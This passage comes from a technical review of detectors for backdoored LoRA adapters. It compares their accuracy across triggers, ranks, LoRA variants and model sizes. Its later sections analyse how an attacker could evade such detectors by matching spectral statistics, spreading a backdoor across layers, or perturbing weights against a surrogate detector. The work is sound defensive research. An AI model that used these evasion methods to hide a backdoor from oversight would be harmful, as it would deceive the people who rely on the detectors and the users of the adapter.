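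Training on a broader collection sometimes made the detector worse. Z-PEFT's AUROC on the grammatical trigger was 0.996 after training on the biblical style alone, 0.910 after training on three news-sorting attacks, and 0.878 after training on everything else. On the Manchester United backdoors at rank 256, a detector trained only on other ranks of the same attack reached an AUROC of 0.9999, while the one trained on everything else reached 0.887. Repository operators who don't know what they will receive have to use the general detector and accept some loss in performance.

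### Other ranks and other kinds of adapter

Changing the rank does much less harm. PEFTGuard, trained only on rank 256, was at least 96% accurate on eight other ranks from 8 to 2,048. Z-PEFT's AUROC on ranks left out of its training was at least 0.98 up to rank 1,024 and 0.96 at rank 2,048.

Lelle's norm statistic, which measures how unevenly training changed the different matrices, still separates clean from poisoned adapters at other ranks, but it needs a new threshold because the statistic grows with rank. The threshold that worked perfectly at rank 16 caught none of three poisoned adapters at rank 8, and at rank 32 it flagged all three poisoned adapters and all three clean ones. The problem is again a misplaced threshold, which a defender can easily correct by reading the rank from the adapter's files and calibrating for it.

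The variant of LoRA can matter far more. PEFTGuard, trained on ordinary LoRA adapters, was at least 99% accurate on three variants: QLoRA, which compresses the base model during training; LoRA+, which trains A and B at different speeds; and DoRA, which treats the size and direction of the weights separately. On AdaLoRA, which adjusts the rank of each update during training according to how important the update seems, its accuracy was 50% and its AUROC was 0.00. Z-PEFT also did poorly on AdaLoRA. When Pitzalis and colleagues tested it on each variant after leaving that variant out of training, its AUROC was 0.26 for AdaLoRA and above 0.99 for each of the others.

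PEFTGuard's AUROC of 0.00 on AdaLoRA adapters means that it scored every benign adapter higher than every backdoored one, whereas guessing would give 0.5. Reversing the scores would raise its AUROC to 1.00 and Z-PEFT's from 0.26 to 0.74. The weights of AdaLoRA adapters therefore contain plenty of information about which ones are backdoored, but the detectors' learned scoring rules tended to rank them backwards. Both detectors separate these adapters perfectly once the training set includes AdaLoRA examples.

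A defender who hasn't seen labelled AdaLoRA adapters can't tell from the scores that they are reversed. Lowering the threshold helps against unfamiliar triggers but makes matters worse here, because with an AUROC of 0 the detector would flag every benign AdaLoRA adapter before it caught the first backdoored one. Until a defender has calibrated the detector for AdaLoRA, it is safer to give no verdict on such adapters and send them to a behavioural test.

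However, the AdaLoRA backdoors in PADBench work on only 11% of triggered inputs on average, compared with 59% for ordinary LoRA adapters of the same rank and trigger, so the results don't establish that detectors would also rank reliable AdaLoRA backdoors below benign adapters. It is also odd that the backdoored and benign adapters differ so consistently when the backdoor rarely works. As with Lelle's failed backdoors, the detector may be responding to an effect of the poisoned training data that has little to do with the hidden behaviour.

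### From 1.5 billion weights to 7 billion

Lelle repeated the Qwen 2.5 experiment on the larger 7B model, keeping the task, trigger, rank and training procedure the same. The norm statistic had separated clean and poisoned adapters perfectly on the 1.5B model, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 on the 7B model. There were 4 clean and 19 poisoned adapters, and the poisoned adapter had the higher value in 49 of the 76 possible pairs.

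Lelle compares the average shift that poisoning causes with the standard deviation among clean adapters. In units of one ten-thousandth, the figures are:

| Model | Average shift | Standard deviation of clean adapters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.046 | 0.011 | about 4.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.0053 | 0.021 | about 0.26 |

So the signal shrank to about a ninth of its former size while the noise nearly doubled. The noise comes from the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a training run. Values ranged from 0.573 to 0.600 for adapters trained with seed 1, from 0.614 to 0.638 for seed 2, and from 0.623 to 0.642 for seed 42, and each range included both clean and poisoned adapters. Every adapter with seed 1, even the most heavily poisoned, had a lower value than every adapter with the other two seeds, including the clean ones. Lelle attributes this to the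 adapter's random starting weights, but the seed also determined the order of the training data and the choice of examples to poison, so any of the three could be the cause.

Even the small remaining shift may come from the training seed rather than the poisoning. Fifteen of the poisoned adapters had between 3 and 15 poisoned examples and were split equally among the three seeds. The statistic averaged 0.614 for these adapters and 0.613 for the clean ones. Nearly all of the shift comes from the other four, which had 20 to 50 poisoned examples. Lelle trained all four with seed 42, the seed with the highest values. Weak backdoors don't explain the lack of a signal, because with 15 poisoned examples the backdoor worked on 96% of triggered prompts, yet the statistic's average was the same as for clean adapters.

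Lelle tried eighteen other statistics on the 7B adapters, and none had an AUROC above 0.70. The best, the average norm of the MLP updates, caught 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters at a threshold that flagged no clean adapters. A behavioural test that Lelle calibrated on the smaller model kept working on the larger one.

All of these results rest on only four clean adapters, so an AUROC of 0.64 has a standard error of about 0.14, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from below 0.4 to above 0.9. Lelle argues that more clean adapters would not make the statistic work. This is correct for a threshold that must flag no clean adapter, because a larger sample can raise the highest clean value but never lower it. The AUROC, however, could rise or fall. The spread between seeds is better evidence than the AUROC because it appears in the poisoned adapters as well as the four clean ones.

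Detection does not always collapse on large models. On adapters for the 13B version of Llama 2, PEFTGuard was 99.7% accurate and Z-PEFT had an AUROC of 0.998. Both detectors learned from labelled adapters for that same model, and they combine evidence from many matrices, while Lelle's statistic reduces the whole adapter to one number. The adapters also had a rank of 256 instead of 16. Any of these differences might explain why detection still worked.

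But these results don't show that a detector trained on one model works on another. A trained PEFTGuard detector can't run on a new model whose matrices differ in shape or number, because its network accepts only inputs of a fixed size. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues fitted a separate WSD detector for each of the three base models, and these detectors rely on different matrices. The one for Qwen relies most on the value matrix, while the one for Llama relies on a mix of the query, key and output matrices.

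Lelle's results for a third model, Llama 3.2 1B, show the same pattern. The norm statistic had an AUROC of 0.56, close to chance, while the average of the norms perfectly separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. A statistic unrelated to poisoning would rank all three poisoned adapters above the clean ones one time in twenty, and Lelle examined nineteen statistics, so this is weak evidence that the average norm is the right one for Llama. To find out which statistic works on a given base model, a defender has to train clean and poisoned adapters for that model, with enough seeds to see how much the values vary by chance.

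## What the mathematics says about matching spectra and spreading across layers

The failures described so far ask nothing of the attacker beyond choosing a trigger or a LoRA variant that the detector hasn't seen. An attacker who knows which statistics a detector computes can go further and train the adapter to have normal values on them. Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly the adapter does what its trainer wants. For a backdoored adapter that must also look benign, the loss has the general form

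L = L_task + L_backdoor + λ · D(s(ΔW), s_benign)

L_task is large when the adapter makes mistakes on ordinary inputs, and L_backdoor is large when the trigger fails. In the last term, s(ΔW) stands for the detector's statistics, s_benign for their typical values in benign adapters, and D for the distance between the two. The weight λ sets how much performance the attacker will give up to make the adapter look normal.

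A short argument shows which way the trade-off runs. Write F for L_task + L_backdoor. Let a be the best possible adapter for some weight λ₁, and b the best for a larger weight λ₂. Then

F(a) + λ₁D(a) ≤ F(b) + λ₁D(b) and F(b) + λ₂D(b) ≤ F(a) + λ₂D(a)

Adding the two inequalities gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(D(b) − D(a)) ≤ 0, so b looks at least as normal as a. The first inequality then gives F(a) ≤ F(b), so b performs no better than a. More stealth therefore never improves performance, but it doesn't necessarily reduce it, because F(b) may equal F(a). Evasion reduces performance only if the statistics measure something the backdoor needs.

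The worked examples below are illustrations with invented numbers. They show how the statistics behave, and they are not estimates for real adapters.

### Equal spectra, different behaviour

Each singular value σᵢ comes with an input direction vᵢ and an output direction uᵢ, called singular vectors. The update acts on an input x as follows:

ΔWx = σ₁(v₁·x)u₁ + … + σᵣ(vᵣ·x)uᵣ

The product vᵢ·x measures how far x points along vᵢ. Of all this, the spectrum records only the σᵢ.

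Two updates can match on every spectral statistic even though only one has a working backdoor. For example, suppose an input consists of two numbers, the first for how much a text is about sport and the second for whether it contains the trigger. One update multiplies the first number by 3 and the second by 1, and another multiplies the first by 1 and the second by 3, so both have the spectrum (3, 1). For a text that contains the trigger and has nothing to do with sport, the input is (0, 1). The first update returns (0, 1) and the second returns (0, 3). If the model changes its answer whenever the second number in the output exceeds 2, only the second update has a working backdoor.

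In a real adapter, the directions contain nearly all of the information. A rank-r update to a d × d matrix has r(2d − r) independent parameters. For d = 4,096 and r = 8, that is 65,472 parameters, of which the spectrum fixes eight.

There is evidence that these directions correspond to what a model has learned. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtracted a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version and extracted the twenty strongest output directions of the difference for two matrices in each layer. They recorded how closely the model's activations normally line up with each direction and flagged inputs outside that range. Across nine backdoored setups, this caught 93% to 100% of trigger uses, with a false positive rate below 1%. In one model, poisoned during training on human feedback, a single direction cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts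 without it. That direction was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so a statistic based on the largest singular value would have measured some other change.

Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, measured how adapters change the direction associated with refusing in Llama-3.1-8B's activations. They calculated this direction for each layer by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones, then compared it with and without the adapter, ignoring its length. One clean adapter turned it moderately, and five backdoored adapters turned it considerably further, even though the test prompts contained no trigger. However, these backdoors were designed to switch off refusals, so a backdoor that rigs film reviews might not change this direction. Both this measurement and Zhong and Raghunathan's monitoring require running the model.

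The two spectral detectors keep some information about directions. WSD's kurtosis depends on the individual entries of the update, which generally change when the singular vectors do, but it adds only one number per matrix. Z-PEFT computes a separate spectrum for each attention head's block of rows. For example, suppose an update has four rows, two for each head:

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Whole spectrum | Spectrum by head |
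|---|---|---|---|---|
| First update | (3, 0), (0, 0) | (0, 3), (0, 0) | (3, 3) | (3, 0) and (3, 0) |
| Second update | (3, 0), (0, 3) | (0, 0), (0, 0) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) and (0, 0) |

Z-PEFT would tell these two apart, and a detector that uses only the spectrum of the whole matrix would not.

However, splitting an update by rows captures some information about its output directions but none about its input directions. Let Q be a rotation of the input space. The update ΔWQ responds to different inputs from ΔW, but each head's block has the same singular values as before, because a rotation doesn't change lengths. If the same Q rotates a layer's query and value updates, the spectra of their sum also stay the same, and so do all of Z-PEFT's features. This matters because an adapter recognises a trigger through its input directions. Two adapters that respond to entirely different inputs can therefore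 have identical Z-PEFT features. An attacker can't necessarily turn an honest adapter into a backdoored one by rotating it, since the rotation would also ruin the honest task. PEFTGuard takes in every entry of the update, so it at least receives the information needed to distinguish two such adapters.

### A floor on the largest singular value

The spectrum does limit what an update can do. For any input x,

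|ΔWx| ≤ σ₁|x|

where the bars stand for length. The two sides are equal when x points along v₁. If a backdoor needs the update to change a matrix's output by a length m, and triggered inputs to that matrix have length c, then σ₁ must be at least m/c. With m = 40 and c = 10, the floor is 4. Rearranging the directions or changing the other singular values cannot lower it.

This floor helps the defender only if it is higher than σ₁ in benign adapters, and it may well be lower. A trigger that lines up well with the adapter can have a large effect while σ₁ remains modest. For example, if an update has spectrum (4, 1, 1, 1), an input of length 10 along its first direction produces a change of length 40. An input of the same length in a random direction in 4,096 dimensions produces a change of about 0.7, because only around 1/64 of its length falls along any given direction.

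Real activations don't point in random directions, so the contrast in practice is likely to be smaller. *LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar contrast in 75 backdoored adapters for five base models. It scored the activations that come out of the thin matrix A, with a high score meaning that a few words of the prompt produced an unusually large activation. Prompts with the trigger scored higher than clean prompts in every adapter, with a median ratio of 1.78. The weights, and therefore the spectrum, were the same for both kinds of prompt, so the difference came from how the prompts interacted with the adapter's input directions, which singular values don't describe.

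The closest theoretical result concerns the reverse situation. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, start with a base model that already contains a backdoor and ask when a LoRA adapter trained on clean data can override it. For a single linear classifier and inputs of length 1, they conclude that an update multiplied by a factor s overrides the backdoor if

s > (ρ_bd ÷ ρ_eff) × (σ_pre ÷ σ_Δ)

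Here σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of the base matrix and the update. The backdoor's strength, relative to that of the base matrix, is ρ_bd. The alignment term ρ_eff is how strongly the update pushes towards the correct answer, minus how much the trigger can disturb that push. If ρ_bd is 0.5, ρ_eff is 0.25 and the base matrix is ten times as strong as the update, s must exceed 20. Doubling the alignment to 0.5 halves this to 10. (The formula is right if ρ_bd is the backdoor's exact strength. Luong and Chen's assumption says only that the backdoor is at least that strong, and a stronger one would need a larger s.)

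Luong and Chen's condition is sufficient for overriding the backdoor. The inequality for |ΔWx| gives a necessary condition, s·σ_Δ > ρ_bd·σ_pre, which must be met however good the alignment is. In their experiments, multiplying an ordinary LoRA update by a moderate factor left the attack success rate near its maximum, but a large enough factor made it drop sharply. At a factor of 128, accuracy on ordinary inputs also fell. Adapters that they trained to be better aligned produced the same drop in attack success with much smaller factors.

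A malicious adapter faces a similar task, since it has to override the base model's answer. By analogy, it needs a minimum strength, which is lower when alignment is good. This evidence supports only an analogy. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues cite Luong and Chen in support of the claim that a backdoor's simple rule dominates the update, but Luong and Chen studied adapters trained on clean data to remove a backdoor and didn't measure any malicious ones.

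### Matching several statistics at once

A floor on σ₁ is more useful when combined with other statistics. Suppose a backdoor needs σ₁ = 4 and ordinary training gives the update the spectrum (4, 1, 1, 1). Suppose also that benign adapters of rank 4 have nearly flat spectra and a norm of about 4.4. The backdoored update has a normal norm, but its entropy is too low. The table shows this update and three attempts to correct it.

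| Spectrum | σ₁ | Norm | Concentration | Entropy | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4.36 | 0.57 | 1.15 | 1.19 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 4 |
| 2.18, four times | 2.18 | 4.36 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 4 |
| 4, then 0.45 fifteen times | 4 | 4.36 | 0.37 | 2.36 | 1.19 |

Raising the three weaker values to 4 maximizes the entropy for rank 4, but it also raises the norm from 4.36 to 8. Flattening the spectrum at the original norm reduces σ₁ to 2.18, so the backdoor loses the strength it needs. The last row uses a rank of 16 and adds a long tail of weak directions. This raises the entropy and lowers the concentration without affecting σ₁ or the norm, but the stable rank doesn't change, because it equals the squared norm divided by σ₁². An attacker who must keep σ₁ at 4 and the norm at 4.36 gets a stable rank of 1.19 whatever the other values are.

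So a detector that uses several statistics together can constrain an attacker more than the same statistics would one at a time. Correlations between them make the constraint tighter. Take two statistics that each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in benign adapters, with a correlation of 0.95. An adapter with the values 1 and −1 is unremarkable on either statistic. But benign adapters almost never have one value high and the other low, and the squared distance that takes the correlation into account is

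(1² − 2 × 0.95 × 1 × (−1) + (−1)²) ÷ (1 − 0.95²) = 40

If the statistics are normally distributed, 99% of benign adapters have a squared distance below 9.2. An adapter with the values 1 and 1 would have a squared distance of about 1.

WSD and Z-PEFT don't take full advantage of this, because their logistic regressions only add up weighted statistics. An attacker only has to keep the total below the threshold, and a benign-looking value on one statistic can offset a suspicious value on another. Pitzalis and colleagues describe a backdoored QLoRA adapter for which this happened without any attempt at evasion. Its effective rank (a measure derived from the entropy) and several singular values pointed towards a backdoor, but its norms and entropy pointed the other way. The total was −0.04, just under the decision boundary at 0, so Z-PEFT passed the adapter. A defender could add a second test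 that flags any adapter far from the benign collection in any direction, as in the calculation above, but benign adapters for unfamiliar tasks may also be far from the collection.

The constraint is also looser when benign adapters vary more. If their norms range from 3 to 10, a norm of 8 would not reveal a poisoned adapter. In WSD's data, the norm separated benign from poisoned adapters only slightly better than chance, which suggests that an attacker has considerable room to change it.

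### Spreading the change over layers

An attacker can also divide the backdoor among many layers. Suppose a detector computes one statistic for each of a model's 32 layers, and in benign adapters these statistics vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. A backdoor confined to one layer raises that layer's statistic by 8. Spread evenly, it raises each statistic by 8/32, or 0.25.

If a score has normally distributed noise with the same standard deviation in both classes, then

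AUROC = Φ(shift ÷ (√2 × standard deviation))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. A detector that uses one layer has a shift of 0.25 after the change is spread, and its AUROC is Φ(0.18), or 0.57. A detector that adds up all 32 statistics has a total shift of 8 either way. Its noise has a standard deviation of √32, or 5.66, so its AUROC is Φ(1), or 0.84, both before and after. The table adds two other ways of combining the layers, with approximate values.

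| Score | Change in one layer | Change spread over 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Statistic of the affected layer | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Largest of the 32 statistics | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Sum of the squared statistics | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Sum of the statistics | 0.84 | 0.84 |

No score in the table is best in both columns. The sum detects a concentrated change less well than the other scores because it includes noise from 31 layers that carry no signal. A defender can compute both the sum and the largest value with hardly any extra computation, so the attacker has to pass both tests.

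The third row shows why detectors based on norms are vulnerable to spreading. Squaring gives large values extra weight: one shift of 8 contributes 8² = 64, while 32 shifts of 0.25 contribute 32 × 0.0625 = 2. A Frobenius norm is built from squares in the same way. If an honest update N has a backdoor component M added to it, then

‖N + M‖² = ‖N‖² + 2⟨N, M⟩ + ‖M‖²

The middle term measures how closely N and M align, and is zero if they are at right angles. In that case, a component of size 8 in one layer adds 64 to the adapter's summed squared norms, while 32 components of size 0.25, each in a different layer, add only 2. If each layer's honest update has a norm of 10, the concentrated component raises its layer's norm to 12.8, while each spread component raises its layer's norm to only 10.003. Summing the norms across all the layers barely reveals the spread components.

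Only statistics that change in proportion to the size of the backdoor component can therefore reach the AUROC of 0.84. A norm has this property to the extent that the backdoor points in the same direction as the honest update. A weighted sum of the update's entries also has it if the weights pick out a direction that backdoors share. PEFTGuard could in principle learn such a sum, but Sun and colleagues didn't test whether it has.

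Spreading the backdoor across layers also lowers the minimum σ₁ each matrix needs. If 32 matrices each provide an equal part of the required response and the parts add up, each needs only 1/32 of the strength that a single matrix would need.

### How far real adapters fit the example

The calculation assumes that noise is independent across layers, which favours the defender. If the statistics of every pair of layers have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the sum rises from 5.66 to 11.5, and its AUROC falls to 0.69. Some correlation is likely, because the layers of an adapter share a task, training set and random seed.

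A plain sum across layers works best when every layer has equal noise, but when the noise is unequal, a defender does better by giving the less noisy layers more weight. Results from Obidov and colleagues show how large the benefit can be. Their system uses activations to reject individual prompts, and it monitors the 5% of adapted matrices whose scores vary least on clean prompts. It rejected 98.5% of prompts with a trigger, compared with 81.2% when monitoring all the matrices, 54.9% with a random 5%, and 12.4% with only the last adapted layer. It also rejected 3.4% of clean prompts, against 2.3% for the full set, but this difference is too small to explain the gain. A weight-only detector could similarly look for matrices that vary little among benign adapters, though an attacker who knew the selection rule would have reason to put the backdoor in other matrices.

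A backdoor is also easier to detect in some layers than in others. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained adapters at different layers and scored how well the benign ones separated from the poisoned ones, combining four measures into a number between 0 and 1. At rank 16 the score was 0.27 at layer 3, 0.07 at layer 9, 0.79 at layer 21 and 0.74 at layer 27. The high score at layer 21 is a good reason for WSD to examine that layer, but the low scores at layers 3 and 9 suggest that a backdoor is harder to detect in the early layers. The paper doesn't report whether a backdoor works as well there.

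The assumption that the layers' contributions add up is the most doubtful. Lelle's experiment, which replaced the outputs of a backdoored adapter's matrices with those of a clean adapter, offers a rough check. If 28 layers contributed equally to a sum, replacing four of them would remove a seventh of the effect. But when the outputs of the MLP's final matrix were replaced in four consecutive layers, the attack success rate fell from 73% to below 30% for 13 of the 25 possible groups. Either the backdoor was concentrated in the middle and late layers, or its parts worked in sequence, so that disrupting any of them stopped it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the replacement also blocks whatever earlier layers pass through those matrices. In either case, ordinary training had not produced the evenly spread backdoor of the example, and forcing a backdoor into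 that form might weaken it.

It is unknown how much spreading out the update would weaken the backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues name diffuse updates as an untested threat, but they mean updates spread across the four attention matrices or across singular directions. They don't mention spreading across layers, although a detector that reads a single layer is especially vulnerable to it. The floor on σ₁ gives some support to their expectation that the backdoor would weaken if the update were spread within one matrix, because the norm would have to rise or the strength would have to fall. The mathematics gives much less reason to expect this when the update is spread across layers. A direct test would train backdoored adapters with increasingly diffuse updates and record whether each adapter's trigger works and whether the adapter passes the detector. None of the works discussed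 here has done this.

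## Adapters altered to fool a copy of the detector

The nearest thing to such a test is an experiment that Sun and colleagues ran on PEFTGuard. They altered the weights of finished backdoored adapters, rather than training new ones, and measured how many passed the detector and how the changes affected the adapters. They concluded that an attacker can evade PEFTGuard, but only at "a considerable cost". Their figures support a weaker conclusion: evasion makes the backdoor less reliable on average, but it often doesn't reduce ordinary performance, and some of the altered adapters probably evade the detector with the backdoor almost intact.

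### The adapters and the ways of altering them

The test used LoRA adapters for Llama-2-7B, trained on the IMDB film review dataset. Before alteration, their clean accuracy (the share of reviews without a trigger that they labelled correctly) was 97.1%. The trigger worked 99.9% of the time, and PEFTGuard detected every adapter. These figures match those for the PADBench adapters whose trigger is the sentence about a 3D movie, so the test probably used those. Sun and colleagues hold out a fifth of that group for testing, which is 50 backdoored adapters.

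A clean accuracy of about 0.5 is no better than guessing. Sun and colleagues report that, without any attack, the model gives the attacker's answer to 4.6% of the triggered reviews, so an attack success rate near 0.05 means that the backdoor is gone.

They altered the adapters in five ways:

- Gaussian noise adds random numbers to the weights.
- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, moves every weight by the same amount in whichever direction makes the surrogate detector's score look more benign.
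- I-FGSM does this in several smaller steps and works out the directions afresh at each one.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, also takes repeated steps and pulls the weights back whenever they stray beyond a set distance from their original values.
- C&W, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, looks for a small change that makes the surrogate return the wrong verdict.

Adding noise requires no knowledge of the detector, but the other four methods need the surrogate, which here had the same training data and settings as the real PEFTGuard. A change that fools the surrogate may not fool the real detector.

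### Random noise

Sun and colleagues tried two versions of the noise. One varied its size, and the other varied the share of weights that received it.

| Noise | Evasion rate | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Varying size, weak | 0% | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Varying size, medium | 0% | 0.947 | 0.988 |
| Varying size, strong | 0% | 0.646 | 0.793 |
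| Varying share, weak | 0% | 0.961 | 0.978 |
| Varying share, medium | 0% | 0.920 | 0.952 |
| Varying share, strong | 0% | 0.791 | 0.962 |

No adapter passed, even when the noise had seriously reduced accuracy on the ordinary task. With 50 adapters, each of these zeros is compatible with a true evasion rate of up to about 6%. The high attack success rate in the last row is weak evidence that the backdoor still worked. The attacker's answer is "positive", so an adapter damaged enough to call every review positive would have an attack success rate of 1 and a clean accuracy of about 0.5.

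These results offer little reassurance, because random noise is a very inefficient way to change a detector's score. Suppose the score depends equally on n weights and each weight moves by a small amount ε. If every weight moves in the direction that helps the attacker, the effects add up to n × ε. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically about √n × ε. The adapters in this test had a rank of 256 and changed two matrices in each of 32 layers, which makes about 134 million weights. The coordinated change is then about 11,600 times as effective as the random one. Real detectors depend on some weights more than others, which reduces the ratio, but it remains large. The noise test therefore shows that PEFTGuard tolerates accidental changes, such as small rounding errors in a file, but provides very little evidence about deliberate ones.

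### Changes aimed at the surrogate

The coordinated changes did evade detection. In the next table, "weak", "medium" and "strong" indicate how much a weight may change, with the same limits in all three methods that use these labels. The C&W settings are numbered because they differ in several ways at once and don't form such a scale. The last column includes the standard deviation.

| Method | Evasion rate | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
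|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, weak | 14% | 0.908 | 0.843 ± 0.305 |
| FGSM, medium | 92% | 0.449 | 0.139 ± 0.099 |
| I-FGSM, weak | 16% | 0.971 | 0.983 ± 0.071 |
| I-FGSM, medium | 65% | 0.971 | 0.791 ± 0.354 |
| I-FGSM, strong | 100% | 0.969 | 0.455 ± 0.481 |
| PGD, weak | 21% | 0.971 | 0.975 ± 0.089 |
| PGD, medium | 65% | 0.971 | 0.786 ± 0.350 |
| PGD, strong | 100% | 0.834 | 0.408 ± 0.331 |
| C&W, setting 1 | 34% | 0.971 | 0.940 ± 0.160 |
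| C&W, setting 2 | 83.5% | 0.734 | 0.082 ± 0.168 |
| C&W, setting 3 | 67% | 0.971 | 0.611 ± 0.372 |
| C&W, setting 4 | 70.8% | 0.000 | 0.000 ± 0.000 |
| C&W, setting 5 | 86.8% | 0.970 | 0.570 ± 0.357 |

Sun and colleagues use medium FGSM to illustrate how evasion damages an adapter. It evades detection 92% of the time, but the adapters label reviews less accurately than random guessing would, and the trigger hardly works. For clean accuracy, their table doesn't support their claim that the other three methods lead to the same conclusion. Nine of the thirteen settings evade PEFTGuard at least 65% of the time. In five of those nine, clean accuracy stays within 0.002 of its original value, so a user who tried the adapter on film reviews would notice nothing wrong.

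The remaining four do fit their description. The most extreme is the fourth C&W setting, where clean accuracy is zero. Random guessing would get half the reviews right, so these adapters have presumably stopped the model from giving either answer. About 71% of them pass the detector, but this doesn't help an attacker, because nobody would keep such an adapter.

But an attacker can choose a method that doesn't wreck the adapter, so the damage evasion requires should be judged by the least damaging method that succeeds. Medium FGSM and medium I-FGSM have the same limit on how far a weight may move. FGSM moves every weight the full distance in one step and destroys the adapter, while I-FGSM gets 65% of the adapters past the detector without affecting clean accuracy.

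### What the attacker loses

The attacker does lose some of the backdoor's reliability. At medium strength, the average attack success rate falls from 0.999 to about 0.79, and at full strength it falls to between 0.41 and 0.46. Whether that is a considerable cost depends on what the attacker wants, but PADBench itself offers a comparison. Its backdoors for producing toxic text have an average attack success rate of 0.796 in QLoRA adapters, 0.787 in DoRA adapters and 0.479 in LoRA adapters for the model Flan-T5-XL. Nobody had altered those adapters to evade anything. Sun and colleagues still want PEFTGuard to catch them all. By that standard, most of the adapters that evade PEFTGuard with a backdoor of similar strength are still worth catching. (The tasks differ, and occasional toxic text may matter more than an occasional mislabelled film review.)

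Sun and colleagues report the evasion rate and the attack success rate separately, but not the share of adapters that both pass the detector and have a working backdoor. In principle, the adapters that passed could be the ones that had lost their backdoor, and the detector would then have missed no working backdoors.

The published figures rule this out. In the first C&W setting, for example, 34% of the adapters passed and the average attack success rate was 0.940. Even if the trigger worked every time in the 66% that PEFTGuard caught, those adapters would contribute only 0.66 to the average. The other 0.28 must come from the 34% that passed, so the trigger worked on an average of at least 82% of inputs in those adapters (0.28 ÷ 0.34).

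The standard deviations allow a stronger conclusion, provided that they describe the spread from one adapter to another. Sun and colleagues don't say so, though it is the natural reading. Let x be one adapter's attack success rate, m the average and s the standard deviation. The quantity x(1 − x) is zero when a trigger always or never works and largest when it works half the time. Its average over all the adapters is

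m(1 − m) − s²

For strong I-FGSM, this is 0.455 × 0.545 − 0.481², or about 0.017. That is close to zero, so nearly all the triggers must work either almost always or almost never. Some adapters seem to have kept their backdoor while others lost it, so the average of 0.455 probably doesn't mean that each backdoor became half as reliable.

The same quantity gives a minimum for the first group. When x is at most 0.5, x is no larger than 2x(1 − x), so the adapters whose triggers work half the time or less contribute at most 2 × 0.017, or about 0.03, to the average of 0.455. The others must contribute the remaining 0.42. No adapter can have a rate above 1, so at least about 42% of the adapters have a trigger that works more than half the time. By a similar argument, roughly a quarter or more have one that works over 90% of the time. Every adapter in this setting passed the detector, and clean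 accuracy was 0.969 with a standard deviation of only 0.008, so the adapters whose triggers usually work meet all three of the attacker's requirements.

The minimum is lower for settings where only some adapters passed, because the detector may have caught the ones with the best backdoors. The table gives the minimums for five settings in which clean accuracy hardly changed, though the true figures may be much higher.

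| Method | Evasion rate | Average attack success among adapters that passed, at least | Share of all adapters that passed with a trigger that works more than half the time, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| C&W, setting 1 | 34% | 0.82 | 21% |
| I-FGSM, medium | 65% | 0.68 | 36% |
| PGD, medium | 65% | 0.67 | 34% |
| C&W, setting 5 | 86.8% | 0.50 | 20% |
| I-FGSM, strong | 100% | 0.46 | 42% |

These figures are approximate because the evasion rates behind them have standard deviations of up to 13 percentage points. An attacker needs only one adapter to publish, so if 42% of attempts succeed, the attacker will need between two and three attempts on average. Making a couple of extra adapters is a small burden compared with accepting a backdoor that works half as often.

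### What the experiment cannot settle

The largest gap in this experiment is that the attacker altered adapters that were already trained. Sun and colleagues describe perturbations meant to change the detector's verdict, but they describe nothing that protects the trigger or the ordinary task while the weights change. If either survived, it was by luck or because the changes were small. An attacker could instead train the adapter to evade the detector, respond to the trigger and perform the ordinary task all at once. The measured damage is therefore an upper limit on what an attacker must accept, since a more capable attacker can always fall back on this method. Sun and colleagues treat it as the minimum for any attacker.

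Other features of the design favoured the attacker. Someone who had to train the surrogate on a smaller or different collection might produce changes that transfer less well. The paper doesn't report how many altered adapters fooled the surrogate, so it isn't clear whether the 35% that PEFTGuard caught at medium strength had failed to fool the surrogate too, or had fooled it but not the original. If they had fooled the surrogate, a defender could benefit from keeping the training collection private or combining several detectors trained on different data. The rank of 256 also gave the attacker 32 times as many weights to adjust as an adapter of rank 8 would.

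The paper doesn't make clear whether the changes were made to the matrices A and B or to their product BA. An adapter file stores A and B, while PEFTGuard takes BA as input. Perturbing A and B still produces an ordinary LoRA file. If the attacker perturbs BA directly, the result will generally no longer have rank 256, so no adapter file of that rank can store it exactly. The evasion rates would then overstate how well an attacker could evade detection with a publishable LoRA adapter.

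Sun and colleagues did not test how a defender could respond either. They report evasion at a single threshold, with no AUROC for the altered adapters, so a lower threshold might have caught many of them. They also did not retrain PEFTGuard with altered adapters in its training set. Retraining might help it recognise new altered adapters, although the attacker could then build a new surrogate too.

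Finally, these results cover only one task, one base model and, apparently, one trigger. Labelling reviews is a simple task with two possible answers, and it may tolerate changes to the weights better than writing code or following long instructions does. Film-review adapters might also lose their backdoors more easily or less easily than others. The results show that PEFTGuard can be evaded, since one success is enough for that, but they are a poor basis for estimating how difficult evasion is in general.

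### No comparable test for WSD or Z-PEFT

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues report no adaptive test of their detector, WSD. Pitzalis and colleagues report none for Z-PEFT either, although it dates from August 2026, over a year after PEFTGuard appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Of the three detectors, only PEFTGuard has evidence about adaptive attackers. That evidence is unfavourable, but it is no reason to think WSD and Z-PEFT are safer.

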